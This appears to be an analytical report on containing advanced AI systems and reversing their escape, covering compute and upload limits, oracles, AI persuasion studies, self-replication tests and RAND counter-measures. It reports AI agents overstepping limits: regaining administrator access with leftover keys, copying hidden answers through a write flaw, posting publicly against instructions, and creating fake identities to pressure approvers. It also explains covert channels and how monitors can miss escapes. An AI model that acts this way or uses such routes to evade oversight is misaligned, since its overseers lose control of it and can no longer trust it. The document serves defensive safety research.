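External defenders could also try to slow the system's improvement by limiting its computing power, shared memory and write access. If they lengthened the doubling time from 4.7 months to 8, its ability would multiply by 2.8 each year instead of 5.9.

Limiting computing power has a clear effect within a single task. AISI found that models do better on its ranges as they use more tokens, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million, and that recent models benefit the most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million, about 3 per cent of that, would probably have stopped most of the runs well short of the goal. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer.

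But a limit has to shrink as models become more efficient. The same attack cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A limit also restricts useful work. In the July incident, the agents got round individual limits by dividing the work and sharing what they found.

Removing shared memory would make that harder, but the removal has to be thorough. Within days of OpenAI repairing its server in early July, agents invented a new way to leave messages on it. Their model had trained while the first message board was in use, so its training may well have preserved the habit even though the messages were gone. On July 19, a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding a container doesn't remove files stored elsewhere or habits stored in a model's weights, which is a good reason for OpenAI's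 decision to stop training the models derived from the one responsible.

Write access matters because an agent can use it to affect what its successors learn. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent used a flaw to write files where it shouldn't have, and copied the hidden answer. Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. Blocking that write would have prevented both the cheating and the reward for it. Write access to training code and safety tests matters for the same reason, and hardware locks on a model's own weights don't protect them.

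A laboratory can also pause its models. OpenAI paused its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn, which would otherwise have brought growth of about 5 per cent at AISI's February rate. That gain is small, so a pause is useful mainly for the repairs people make during it. None of these limits slows anyone else's models, so they help more with a laboratory's own contained system than with outside attackers.

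### The dwell-time data that would settle it

Public reports from 2026 contain too few cases to show a trend in dwell time. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed, which would have the longest dwell times. A falling average could therefore mean either that detection was improving or that more of the hardest cases were going unnoticed.

A laboratory could get better data by planting its own incidents. It would have a model attempt a harmless mock escape at random times, without warning the people on duty, and record the times of the first forbidden action, the first alert, the decision to stop the model and the model's last action. Because the laboratory would know about every attempt, it could count the ones its monitors missed. Some attempts should take place on weekends, because in 2026 OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 and the September incident all came at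 a weekend.

The laboratory would then compare the time it takes to stop the system with the time the system needs to do serious harm. Suppose that three successive models need 40, 15 and 5 hours to do harm. If defenders stop them after 10, 3 and 1 hours, they are keeping pace. If they take 10, 8 and 6 hours, they are getting faster but are still too late to stop the third model. Averages could also hide long delays, since an alarm that usually works in ten minutes offers little protection if one attempt in twenty goes unnoticed for a week.

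The separate intervals would show where the delay comes from. In June, the alert worked but the decision was wrong, while in July the alert came too late. OpenAI's stop switch now takes 35 seconds, so any long delay must come from noticing the problem or deciding what to do. Those are the steps most likely to get harder as models learn to hide.

OpenAI already does some of this. Its October post describes using its strongest models to attack its new offline training environment. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The company then resumed frontier training with stronger defences. The same exercise could measure how long the monitors and staff took to detect each attempt. METR is due to assess OpenAI's monitoring during its largest reinforcement-learning run and would be well placed to publish those times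 for successive models.

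## Can a system be isolated and still be useful?

Monitors and staff would have much less to keep up with if the system could reach nothing outside its container. A computer in a sealed room, with no cables, screen or visitors, would be very safe unless its designers had overlooked a covert channel, but it would be useless. A useful system has to change something outside its container, even if that is only one person's opinion on one question. It therefore needs at least one permitted path to the outside, and the disagreement is over how narrow that path can be before the system is no longer worth running.

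### Effects that people approve and carry out

Stronger barriers prevent a system from bypassing the boundary, but they don't prevent it from sending something through with permission and leaving people to act on it, as in the example of the agent with the wrong dosage table.

When a barrier depends on human approval, an AI may also try to manipulate the people responsible for it. According to *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious updates to an open-source project.

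Effects that spread through people are also hard to undo. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that was instructed to post only on an internal channel but used a public website to post a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but others competing to train the same small model had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries credited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. The idea happened to be harmless, but it spread because others found it useful, and it would have spread in much the same way if OpenAI had approved the post.

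### What a limit on volume protects

One way to narrow a path is to limit how much data can pass through it. If a file has $S$ bytes and the channel carries $r$ bits per second, sending the file takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The table gives some examples.

| What leaves | Size | At one megabit per second | At a hundredth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 25 years |
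| A large collection of source code | 1 gigabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| A long book as plain text | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A harmful command or a short persuasive message | 300 bytes | 0.0024 seconds | 0.24 seconds |

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for such limits on the grounds that a model's weights are much larger than most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on the company's outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set them low enough that an intruder would have great difficulty copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other security. It also found that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

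A company with many customers has to send out a lot of data. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter imagined a 0.64-terabyte model that leaks 128 bytes in every conversation. Leaking the whole model would take about 46 years at 10 million conversations a month, but five and a half months at a billion. The reply was that upload limits depend on a laboratory's total output being roughly the same size as the weights. If the output were a thousand times larger, the limit would have to be so loose that a thief could hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

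Checking the replies could reduce this problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that each piece of a reply came from the claimed model, running without tampering. A thief who has tampered with the software that runs the model can hide data only by changing the replies, so the closer the replies stay to what the model should have written, the less data the thief can hide. But the method doesn't help if the model itself has learned to reveal its weights.

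None of this stops the 300-byte message. Delaying it by 93 days would require limiting the channel to one bit every 55 minutes, or about one yes-or-no answer an hour. Some researchers have proposed channels nearly that narrow.

### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

An Oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, can still cause trouble by giving answers that manipulate the reader. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) begins with an extreme solution, in which the developers switch the Oracle off before anyone reads its answer and reward it only while it is running. The Oracle then has no incentive to manipulate the reader, but it also has no incentive to be helpful.

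Their "counterfactual Oracle" gets around this with a lottery. In a small share of cases, perhaps one in a hundred, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits to find out what happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the Oracle gets no reward and is switched off, and people then read its answer. If $F$ is the true value, $o$ is the Oracle's prediction, and $I$ is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is

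$$R = -I \cdot (F-o)^2.$$

The Oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people read a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted one. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

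Removing the incentive to manipulate means accepting that error. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. That prediction would be accurate only because people had read it.

This makes counterfactual Oracles well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them stop the predicted outcome. For example, a health ministry wants to know how bad an epidemic will get if it does nothing.

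The design works only for questions whose outcome a program can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test the treatment even when they never saw the Oracle's answer. A deeper objection is that the argument holds only if the Oracle's sole goal is its reward. If training gave it another goal, it could pursue that goal through the 99 answers in a hundred that people read. The design therefore needs some alignment to work and isn't purely external security.

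### Answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets the Oracle choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the simplest version, the answers are "yes" and "no". The Oracle could still do useful work, such as choosing the most promising of 32 research projects, which takes only five bits. To judge its choice, the funders could also pay for a project picked at random and compare the results.

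But safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They could ask two Oracles for five bits each, but the two halves together might form a message that neither Oracle could have sent alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check the first half before asking for the second. The strictest level of containment in Babcock and colleagues' guidelines includes securely shuffling yes-or-no answers before anyone sees them, which makes it harder for the AI to arrange them into a message.

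A list also doesn't make the Oracle honest. If the Oracle names a company whose shares will rise, investors may buy them and make the prediction true. This design works best for questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

### Checked proofs and one-way links

A proof checker can act as a filter on a much wider channel. The AI may write a proof of any length, but only a theorem whose proof passes the check gets out. This is enough for a lot of mathematics and for software that must meet a written specification. It also suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a very large number.

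People will usually want to read the proof or run the software, though, which lets more information out. Proofs contain many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables and the order of steps. An AI that had 2,400 free choices between two equally valid options could hide a 300-byte message in them. A program could rewrite every proof in a standard form before anyone reads it, which would remove many of these choices but perhaps not all. Most of what people want from an AI also can't be stated as a theorem. A good business plan, for instance, has no formal definition.

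A one-way link is hardware that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the link points inwards, an AI can read current news or scientific papers but can't send requests out, so it needs another path for its results. If the link points outwards, the AI can publish results, but outsiders can't send it instructions and it gets no reply showing whether an attempted attack worked. The link doesn't make those results safe, however. A one-way link in either direction also rules out work that needs two-way communication with the outside world, such as booking a flight or fixing a fault on a live website.

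### The AI-box experiment

All these designs end with a person reading something, so their security depends heavily on how easily an AI could persuade that person. The most famous evidence comes from two chat games in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played an AI that wanted to get out of its box and his opponent played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Both let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky would have had to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they had kept it in.

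The players had agreed in advance only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and said he had followed the AI's part of them in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may argue, refuse without giving a reason or drop out of character, but must keep talking. The release must be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase does not count. Neither player may reveal the conversation without the other's consent.

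Very little follows from this, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the true success rate were only 22 per cent, the AI would win two games in a row about one time in twenty. The gatekeepers were also not a random sample, since Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Because the logs are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the winning argument would work for a real AI or only in a game with $10 at stake.

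Reports of later games don't give a reliable success rate, and even a long list of them wouldn't, because people choose whether to play and whether to write about it. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two wins and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a loss by the gatekeeper. But in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an AI player describes losing a great deal of time to the details of an imaginary invention.

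If the players reported honestly, the games refute the claim that a determined person can always say no. They don't show what would happen with several gatekeepers, because the rules allow only one. Suppose that releasing an AI takes five votes out of seven, as in the Guillotine design, and that each voter independently has a one-in-five chance of giving in. The chance of release is then about 0.5 per cent, but it could be higher because an argument that works on one voter may well work on the others.

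The rules also leave out the more likely danger. The AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. But a real AI's purpose would be to provide blueprints, code and advice, so its gatekeeper would accept them every day.

### AI persuasion measured against human experts

Much better evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for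 prizes of up to £1,000.

The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | How far the AI was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
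| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 | 4.2 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but didn't produce a statistically significant improvement. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

The last row of the table matters most for containment. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and the limit cut that number from about 37 to 12. So limits on volume weaken persuasion, which you wouldn't expect from the simple calculation about 300-byte messages. But the restricted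 AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, using perhaps two kilobytes per conversation, so a limit that removes an AI's advantage over experts can still leave it persuasive.

The readers were also poor at noticing errors. The accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no relation to whether readers felt the persuader had lied. A laboratory should therefore have somebody check an AI's claims separately, rather than count on reviewers to sense that something is wrong.

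These results don't measure how often an AI could persuade people to release it from containment. The experts competed with the AI to persuade paid members of an online panel, who had no instructions to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Moving a stranger's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting a trained engineer to break a rule. However, the AI had only about 14 minutes, while a laboratory's staff may work with one for months.

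When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests a waiting period before people act on an AI's advice could help. But nobody measured the effect after a day or a week, and most laboratories would not be willing to wait longer than that.

### What isolation cost in 2026

OpenAI's experience that summer gives some idea of how much isolation can slow research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all runs of its frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. Four weeks later, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold, and so was the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier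 research" but gave no figure. Some of the delay came from work on better monitoring and alignment training rather than from isolation.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that testing had slowed while the company upgraded its security. This may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that its limits on Astra will prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own weaknesses.

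A laboratory may not be able to stay isolated if its competitors don't do the same. If isolation halves its research speed while a competitor carries on as before, it will be six months behind after a year. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February 2026, the competitor's models could then handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as the isolated laboratory's models could. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject the strictest containment because it would make them fall behind. They were more hopeful about measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude.

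Convenience can widen a channel even without a competitor. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would find a container usable only up to a point, and that someone would then break a critical protection to get past a limitation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where thirty experts discussed similar pressures on ordinary users, who give agents more permissions to get more autonomy and share personal data for convenience. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but it is easy to see why it would happen. Whoever asks for an exception benefits immediately, while the added risk is small, invisible and shared with everyone else.

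Even sensible adjustments tend to relax safeguards. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative, then tuned them to interrupt less often. The company said it was doing this without weakening them, and needless interruptions are a real problem. But staff see every needless interruption and may never find out about an attempt that a more relaxed monitor misses.

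### How much work needs only a narrow channel

Defenders of isolation reply that the value of an answer has little to do with its length. If a drug company has 1,024 candidate molecules and an AI correctly identifies the one that works, it has sent ten bits and perhaps saved years of laboratory work. The company would test the molecule anyway, so it doesn't have to trust the AI. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check a disproof like that without giving the model access to anything.

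This is a good reply for science and mathematics, but it applies to much less of what companies sell. Customers pay for agents that answer emails, change live software and use websites. This work consists of many small actions that affect the outside world, and checking them all would often take a person about as long as doing the job.

Limiting outgoing traffic is also a weak answer when a system's job is to improve itself. When an AI helps to build its successor, everything it produces can stay inside the laboratory, so the limit would not restrict what it passes on to the next version.

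### Measuring the work that survives

The disagreement would be much easier to settle with measurements of how much useful work an AI can do at each level of isolation. A laboratory could take 500 tasks that its staff and customers need done and run the same model on all of them under five conditions: open internet access, access only to approved sites, offline with copies of the usual code libraries, text answers only, and answers from a fixed list. It would record the value of the finished work and subtract the time people spent checking it. If an agent saves ten hours but its output takes eight hours to check, only two hours count.

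If AI systems kept 90 per cent of their value offline, laboratories would have little excuse for connecting their most capable models to the internet. If they kept only 10 per cent, a rule requiring isolation would probably not last long in a competitive market unless it applied to everyone. The share will differ between kinds of work, so an average could be misleading. OpenAI could already provide some of the evidence, because it moved frontier training to an offline environment in the autumn and could compare research progress before and after. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

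The same trial should measure how much harm the model can still do. The laboratory could have the model slip harmless but clearly forbidden changes into some of its work and argue for them when questioned, then count how many the reviewers approve. Repeating the test with shorter messages and longer waits would show whether the limits that weakened persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also protect trained staff who know the AI may be trying to fool them.

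## Can counter-measures work after a system has got out?

Isolation and trained reviewers make an escape less likely, but neither rules it out. How much that matters depends on whether defenders can reverse an escape. Suppose a laboratory's containment fails once a year on average, but defenders stop 99 out of 100 escaped systems before they do lasting harm. The laboratory would then have about one permanent escape per century. If defenders couldn't reverse any escape, containment would have to fail only once a century to give the same result.

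Stopping a system is easier than undoing what it did. Although a company can replace a stolen password, it can't make a stolen document secret again. Stopping the system still comes first, because it will keep adding to the damage until someone does.

### What an escaped system needs to keep going

AISI's RepliBench tests divide self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping access to that machine for a long time. An escaped system needs some of these abilities even if it never copies itself, and defenders can try to block each one.

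| What the system needs | Counter-measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Revoke and replace them | The system may have created others that nobody knows about |
| Access to other people's machines | Rebuild the machines from a clean copy | The "clean" copy may already contain the intruder's changes |
| Money and rented computers | Freeze the payments and close the accounts | It may have accounts under several names |
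| Contact with its other parts | Cut the network links | Legitimate users lose the links too, and a separate copy can carry on alone |
| Electricity | Cut power to the machine or the building | Everything else on that supply stops, and a stored copy may start again when the power returns |

The order of counter-measures matters. If staff rebuild a machine while the intruder still has a working password, the intruder can log back in. If they revoke one password at a time, the intruder can use the others to create new ones. It is usually safer to cut the links first, then revoke every credential, rebuild the machines and only then reconnect them.

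Other organisations control many of these measures. Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* reports that after AISI's agents misbehaved during its July 2026 tests, GitHub, the code-hosting site, disabled the fake accounts they had created. A laboratory can revoke its own passwords in minutes, but it can't close an account at a bank or cloud company without that company's help.

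### Hosted systems and copied systems

A hosted system's weights stay in its developer's data centre, and the model chooses each step there, even when its agents are changing things on computers all over the world. If the developer stops the model, all of those agents stop choosing new steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were hosted, so OpenAI could end the intrusion largely by shutting down its own runs and connections.

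The developer would still have to clean up what the agent left behind. This can include ordinary programs that keep running without the agent, or passwords that a later agent finds, as happened at OpenAI in July. In an intermediate case, a program on a rented computer sends its questions to a hosted model through a customer account. The developer can stop this by closing the account, but first it has to work out which customer is an escaped agent. The program might also switch to another company's model.

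A copied system's weights are on a machine that the developer doesn't control, so the developer's stop switch no longer affects it and defenders have to find every copy. If there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, about ten survive on average, and the chance of finding them all is less than one in 20,000. For a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, the chance of missing each copy would have to be no more than about one in 10,000.

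However, a large model can't run on most computers. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and each processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, a copy needs at least 13 processors working together. Relatively few organisations own such machines, and they are likely to notice when somebody else is using them. A smaller model can run on many more machines, which makes it harder to find, but it is usually less capable.

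### What replication tests have found

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates in AISI's simplified replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent by 2025, although AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the five best models it tested in the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. It added that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in practice, or would try to without instructions.

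RepliBench tests these abilities separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of the whole sequence, which the research group Palisade ran on a closed network of deliberately vulnerable machines.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
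| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT models are hosted and have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. The 81 per cent therefore means that Opus 4.6 could usually set up a different model on a poorly defended machine when told to, not that it could escape from Anthropic.

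Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how fast such copies could spread. It assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and under that assumption Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If the growth was steady, the number doubled about every 53 minutes. A defender can use such a figure to work out how fast the clean-up has to be. If each copy makes $g$ new copies an hour and survives for $L$ hours on average, the number of copies falls only if

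$$gL < 1.$$

At the simulator's speed, $g$ is about 0.79, so defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 76 minutes. If each copy made only one new copy a week, defenders would have a week. They don't need to find every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

Anthropic's results from October 2026 suggest that real spread would be much closer to the slow end. The company tested whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. According to WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models could reach the same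 level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down." The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the company's reason, which is that there would be no central point for switching it off. Anthropic also expected such systems to spread slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, stresses that these models are cheap and freely available. The first system to spread this way might therefore have no laboratory responsible for stopping it.

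Outside experts were calmer about Palisade's results. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and doubted that a model could do the same in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be easy to notice. This is a good argument about large models, but it is weaker for small ones, because thirty billion parameters stored at four bits each take up only 15 gigabytes, and nobody monitors the network traffic of most household devices, such as ovens. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents spreading on their own.

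### Three last resorts for a system that has spread worldwide

If a capable system spread across the world, shutting down one data centre would not be enough. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do at short notice and without other countries' help. He assumes an extreme case, in which the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government.

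His first option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. But buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would cut it to about a tenth of its strength. Large data centres may therefore be among the better-protected targets, while the power grid would be badly exposed because of its long cables.

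A single explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. People would lose electricity, communications and computers they might need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups or shielded machines. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that where the targets are known, authorities would do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

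The second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do this.

- **Routing.** Networks tell each other which routes data can take. If all the largest network operators withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
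- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable target. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, because names exist mainly for people's convenience.
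- **Physical connections.** Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is physically impossible in any useful amount of time.

Any of these would do serious harm to banking, emergency services, traffic control and the military. At best, they would contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

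The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to deny it to the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This approach would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, although vermin would presumably also slow the computers of any hospital or power station they reached.

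The main difficulty is control. Vermeer would like the vermin to have a switch that turns them off after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A hunter needs enough freedom to beat an unrestrained opponent, and that freedom could make it the next system that nobody can stop. The problem of trusting a defending AI is at its worst here, because the hunter is designed to spread. The hunter's one advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

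He suggests using the options in layers, starting with the specialised AI, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. That order makes sense because an AI that hunts over the internet can't reach much after a shutdown. He still doubts that the combination would be enough, and concludes that countries need to plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

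Vermeer shows convincingly that one country acting alone has no good way to stop an AI that is already everywhere. We can't infer much from this about an AI that has reached only three companies' servers, because he deliberately left out the local measures most likely to work early on, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres.

Defenders could also protect the escaped system's targets. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which gives an optimistic assessment of designing safeguards to protect US infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect against people who misuse an obedient AI, and defenders wouldn't need to find every copy of the escaped system. But defenders would have to secure every water plant and power station against an attacker more capable than any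 they have faced, and ordinary businesses already struggle to install updates.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Even good counter-measures are little use if the people in charge don't know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND explored this problem, beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of senior US national security officials advising the president. Of the 50 places across the four groups, current and former government principals and staff filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

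In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computers and had begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

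The players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly ask China to cooperate while mobilising against it, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

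The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted secure communications, backups for essential services, and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. In all four exercises, they wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could shut them down.

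An exercise like this shows what experienced people would want to know, not whether their plans would work. RAND also gave the players the correct answer after a week, whereas in a real crisis the answer might take longer or be wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it with them, even though it had all their records. A government investigating an attack by a foreign model would have much less evidence.

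### Will the system prepare before anyone notices?

In the pessimistic view, a capable system prepares before it does anything alarming. It collects passwords, opens accounts and copies its weights to several places, so by the time anyone presses the stop switch, it has little effect. AISI warns that escapes of this kind may be especially difficult to reverse. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian a rogue AI would soon be able to spread to thousands of computers, and nobody would be able to stop it.

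The optimistic view is that early escapes will be clumsy and easy to notice, and that the systems will depend on infrastructure other people control. The July agents fit this fairly well, since they overloaded their own message board and ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. A post called *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives a reason why an early system might escape before it was ready, while it was still roughly as capable as a person. If it wanted to preserve its goals, it couldn't safely build a more capable successor until it knew how to give the successor those goals, which is the alignment problem its own developers face.

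The public cases from 2026 favour the optimists, but a well-prepared escape is the kind least likely to become public. The July case gives the pessimists some support. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks earlier but let the runs continue, so the agents had time to prepare even though they weren't especially careful.

Preparation also increases the system's risk of detection, however. Each stolen password or new account is another chance for a monitor to raise an alarm, and a system that prepares for a month has to go unnoticed throughout. The two readings therefore differ mainly on how well monitors detect small, early steps. Both could be right at different times. Careful escapes might follow clumsy ones a year later, particularly if developers respond to the clumsy ones only by training models that get caught less often.

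### Practising the clean-up

A laboratory could run drills to find out how much an escaped system would gain from time to prepare. A red team would plant a harmless stand-in for the system, made of ordinary programs that can't spread. It would hide these programs on machines at the laboratory and a few cooperating companies, and set up spare passwords, rented computers and accounts under false names. The red team would have no preparation time in some drills, and a day, a week or a month in others. The response team would then have to find and remove everything without knowing how much there was.

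Suppose the red team plants 20 items each time. If the response team finds all 20 even when the red team has had a month to prepare, the optimists are probably right about systems no more skilled than the red team. If it finds 20 when the red team has had no time to prepare, 19 after a day and 12 after a month, the laboratory learns that it must detect an escape within hours. The red team should also wait a few weeks after the response team declares the network clean, then check whether any of the red team's passwords still work.

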